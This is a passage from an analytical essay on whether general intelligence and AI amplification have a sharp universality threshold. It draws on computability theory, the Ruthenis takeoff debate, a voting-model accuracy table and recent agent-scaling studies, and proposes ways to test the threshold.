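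Hall suggests that the average person may be "just below the level of universality". He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and notes that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He wonders whether a faster AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 would improve itself at an accelerating rate. These numbers are weak evidence for a threshold, because many people who could do research choose other work and, as Hall acknowledges, IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. Like Hall, Turing placed most people below his threshold, but Zhu reports that Christiano places most humans above his. The three may mean different thresholds, since a mind that rarely produces new ideas by itself could still be an excellent component of a larger system.

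### Intermediate degrees

Computability theory has intermediate levels, even though it is the usual model for a sharp line. A finite automaton, which has no memory beyond its states, can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long expression match. With a stack added, it can, by storing each opening bracket and removing it when the matching one arrives. But one stack isn't enough to check that a string consists of some number of a's, followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's. A linear bounded automaton, whose tape is as long as its input, can do this, and removing the limit on the tape gives a Turing machine.

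In all four cases, the part that applies the rules has a finite number of states, and the levels come from the memory attached to it. Similarly, with the same person in every box, a tree of consultations reaches EXP without pointers and R with them. An experiment that found intermediate capability would therefore not show that the component was partly universal, because the arrangement might have limited the capability.

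There are also intermediate levels among the problems that no Turing machine can solve. In 1944, Post considered problems in which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is the hardest of these, because a machine that could look up its answers could solve all the others. Post asked whether every unsolvable problem of this kind was as hard as the halting problem. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved in the mid-1950s that some are easier.

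Friedberg and Muchnik independently built two sets of numbers, A and B, so that no program could compute either set even if it could look up whether any number was in the other. To defeat a particular program that uses B to compute A, the construction reserves a number x and keeps it out of A. If the program ever answers that x is not in A, the construction puts x into A and tries to leave unchanged the part of B that the program looked at. It does the same with the sets reversed. These efforts can interfere with one another, so the construction ranks them and lets a higher-ranked one undo a lower-ranked one. Each can be undone only finitely many times, so all eventually succeed. Neither set is computable, and neither is as hard as the halting problem, because a program could then use it to compute the other.

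This result shows that some problems are neither computable nor as hard as the halting problem. It applies to the threshold in amplification only by analogy, because every capability of interest there is supposed to be computable. Mathematicians also know of no natural problem at these intermediate levels, only ones constructed for the purpose. The hierarchy of memory types is more directly relevant, since anyone designing an amplified system has to choose a level in it.

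### Crossing the line early and slowly

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to figure out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI first, and that version would already transform the world. He applies the same argument to universality. Designers have to trade properties such as universality and speed against each other, and he expects the best available combinations to improve gradually. A universal system could go unused for years because a specialised system does the same work faster.

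The voting table illustrates how this could happen. A component with 51% accuracy is already eligible, but nobody would choose it because each step would need 23,100 votes. As accuracy rises to 60% and then 90%, the votes per step fall to 230 and then 11. Users would see falling prices, and the date when accuracy passed 50% would not matter in practice. But if accuracy improved quickly, the hundredfold fall in votes between 51% and 60% could still surprise people, since use could rise suddenly even if quality improved continuously.

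Supporters of a sudden change often point to the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for being useful in the ways we care about, and that designers who optimise a system for useful reasoning throughout its development should get something valuable long before it reaches the human level. Richard Ngo criticises this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, though he calls the arguments quite speculative and says that writing the essay moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. We can't tell from the history of one lineage how other minds would improve under different selection.

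### The dispute over a binary property

The clearest defence of a sharp threshold for intelligence is Thane Ruthenis's 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He argues that general intelligence is binary, as Turing-completeness is. He says people can model any mathematical object, at least with pen and paper, and can replace a complicated system with a simpler description when there is too much detail to track, as when they treat a mass of traders as a market. He thinks any mind operating in a world larger than itself needs this ability, and that a system without it is qualitatively less capable.

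Ruthenis concludes that a sharp change in how a mind works could come somewhat before a visible change in what it can do. A system that acquires the ability might initially have little computing power devoted to general reasoning, use that reasoning rarely, or let older habits override it. Modern humans, for example, spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilisations. The possible delay makes the claim harder to test, because slow improvement in behaviour would be compatible with the system having already crossed the threshold.

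A commenter replied that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low and that nothing lies beyond it. Very simple systems such as Rule 110 meet it, and all the difficulty is in finding good programs for them. Cognition might be similar, in which case the neural networks of 1995 could already have reached that threshold. The commenter distinguished a mind's architecture from its algorithms and learned content. The architecture has a sharp threshold, since adding memory to finite control is enough to cross it, but it was crossed long ago. Algorithms and content can keep improving gradually.

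Ruthenis answered that a general mind also needs a planning algorithm that can use any new concept as soon as the mind forms it. If you had forgotten tic-tac-toe, were told the rules, and had an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random, you would probably notice that the centre square is valuable just by analysing the rules. He thinks animals can't do this, because they learn what to do with a new thing only by interacting with it.

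The commenter suspected that Ruthenis was underestimating animals and attributed most of the human advantage to language and culture, which let knowledge accumulate. They also mentioned AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. AIXI is as general as any planner can be, yet approximations of it haven't brought a comparable improvement in results. This is good evidence that generality alone achieves little when resources are limited, although it doesn't rule out a more efficient algorithm of the kind Ruthenis has in mind.

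The two also disagreed about what they would expect if there were no sharp line. Ruthenis would expect some animals to succeed by methods that humans could never understand, and parts of the universe to be permanently incomprehensible. The commenter pointed out that much of nature was incomprehensible to early humans and became less so as people developed better tools and concepts. Human understanding so far fits both accounts. It is also a biased sample, because we may not recognise what we cannot understand.

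Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but expected the quantities behind it, such as the complexity and generality of learned rules of thumb, to change fairly continuously. A system would become universal when these quantities passed some value, without a jump in capability at that point. The commenter thought it plausible that the language models of the time were already universal. Ruthenis replied that a universal system can build new concepts out of its own earlier ones, so its progress becomes self-sustaining. The commenter agreed that this would add a feedback loop but saw no reason for it to be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI systems helping people do AI research.

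By this stage, the two sides mostly disagreed about how fast capability would rise past the threshold. The mathematics of Turing's pile allows both to be partly right. One commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* proposed the sum of a geometric series as a better picture than a switch. As the ratio r between successive terms rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the sum grows from 2 to 10, so improvements below the threshold matter. At r = 1, the sum becomes infinite. Other commenters emphasised practical limits above the threshold. Some programming languages are Turing-complete but so awkward that "only a masochist" would use them, and humans may be in a similar position, since a person needs many years of education to become an aeronautical engineer. Another commenter could see a binary difference only by assuming unlimited memory and time, since differences in resources alone would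 produce a wide range of ability among real minds.

### How to tell the accounts apart

A single test can't distinguish a sharp line from a graded one, even if success rises steeply with component quality. The idealised voting model shows why, because it lets us calculate how accurate a component must be to have a 1%, 50% or 99% chance of a perfect run on the million-step puzzle with a given required lead.

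| Required lead | Accuracy for 1% success | Accuracy for 50% success | Accuracy for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.922 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.864 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.546 |
| 1,000 | 0.5031 | 0.5036 | 0.5046 |

With a lead of three, the success rate rises from near zero to near one over an accuracy range of about 0.014, around 0.991. This apparent threshold disappears when the budget increases. With a lead of ten, the rise is about six times as wide and occurs at much lower accuracy. The curve becomes steep again only at much larger budgets, where the rise is close to an accuracy of one half.

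The useful evidence is how the midpoint moves as the budget grows. In this model, once the required lead is large, doubling it halves the midpoint's distance from one half, so a researcher could estimate the final value without reaching it. If capability were graded with no lower limit, every increase in the budget would let noticeably worse components succeed, and the midpoint would never settle. The midpoint also depends on the length of the task. With a required lead of five, it is about 0.81 for a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 steps, and 0.945 for a task of a million steps. A researcher who lengthened the task without increasing the budget would see the midpoint rise and might mistake this for a property of the component.

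*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) comes close to one part of such a test by measuring how language-model agents perform in three controlled environments as the tasks become more demanding. Success stayed high at first, then passed through a narrow transition and collapsed. It should have declined smoothly if failures came only from the gradual accumulation of errors. The agents generally lost track of the state of the world before they made their first invalid move. Changing the model shifted the point at which the transition occurred, but the overall pattern remained.

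That pattern is evidence that performance changes sharply at a given level of difficulty, but not of a universality threshold, because the position of the change depends on the model. The paper claims only a pattern on a finite set of tests, not a true phase transition in the limit. Accumulated errors can also make the drop look abrupt if the number of steps grows exponentially with difficulty. With an average of one mistake per 1,000 moves, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake falls from 77% with eight disks to 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve.

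Increasing the budget gives less orderly results in realistic tasks than in the voting model. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents carry out tasks on websites by proposing several next actions and choosing the most common one. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, going from one proposal to ten raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, but going to 20 lowered it by 0.2 points. On Online-Mind2Web, 20 proposals reduced success from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because agents described similar actions in different words, which split the vote. A plateau like this could mean that the component is below a threshold, but a better way of counting votes might remove the plateau.

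Even the calculation of a threshold can be circular, as *PACE* (2026) points out for groups of agents that read one another's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right before the discussion. Afterwards, 12 of the 40 wrong answers (30%) have become right and 6 of the 60 right ones (10%) have become wrong. Gains and losses at those rates would balance at an accuracy of 0.3/(0.3+0.1), or 75%. This balance point is above the starting accuracy whenever more answers improve than get worse, so saying that the group started below 75% only restates that accuracy rose and doesn't explain why. *PACE* recommends comparing the changes with those in a control group that doesn't communicate.

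Testing whether the threshold is sharp or graded would require giving the same instructions to many components of different quality and increasing their budgets by large factors. Researchers could gradually lower how well a model carries out steps by replacing a chosen share of its replies with wrong ones. There is no comparable way to control how well it finds procedures. The recursive systems built on GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder performed very differently on the same task, but that comparison covers only two components at one budget, so it doesn't show whether the weaker one would catch up with more consultations.

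One suggestion from the discussion of Ruthenis's essay is to remove everything about a scientific field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data, then give the model the problems that led people to develop the field. Repeating this with models of different quality and with growing numbers of consultations would test the part of the threshold that matters most for Yudkowsky's objection. Ruthenis considers inventing a field too hard a test for detecting a weak general intelligence, so failure would be ambiguous. Researchers could make the test easier by removing a single theorem or method instead, though they would have to check that its consequences weren't still in the data.
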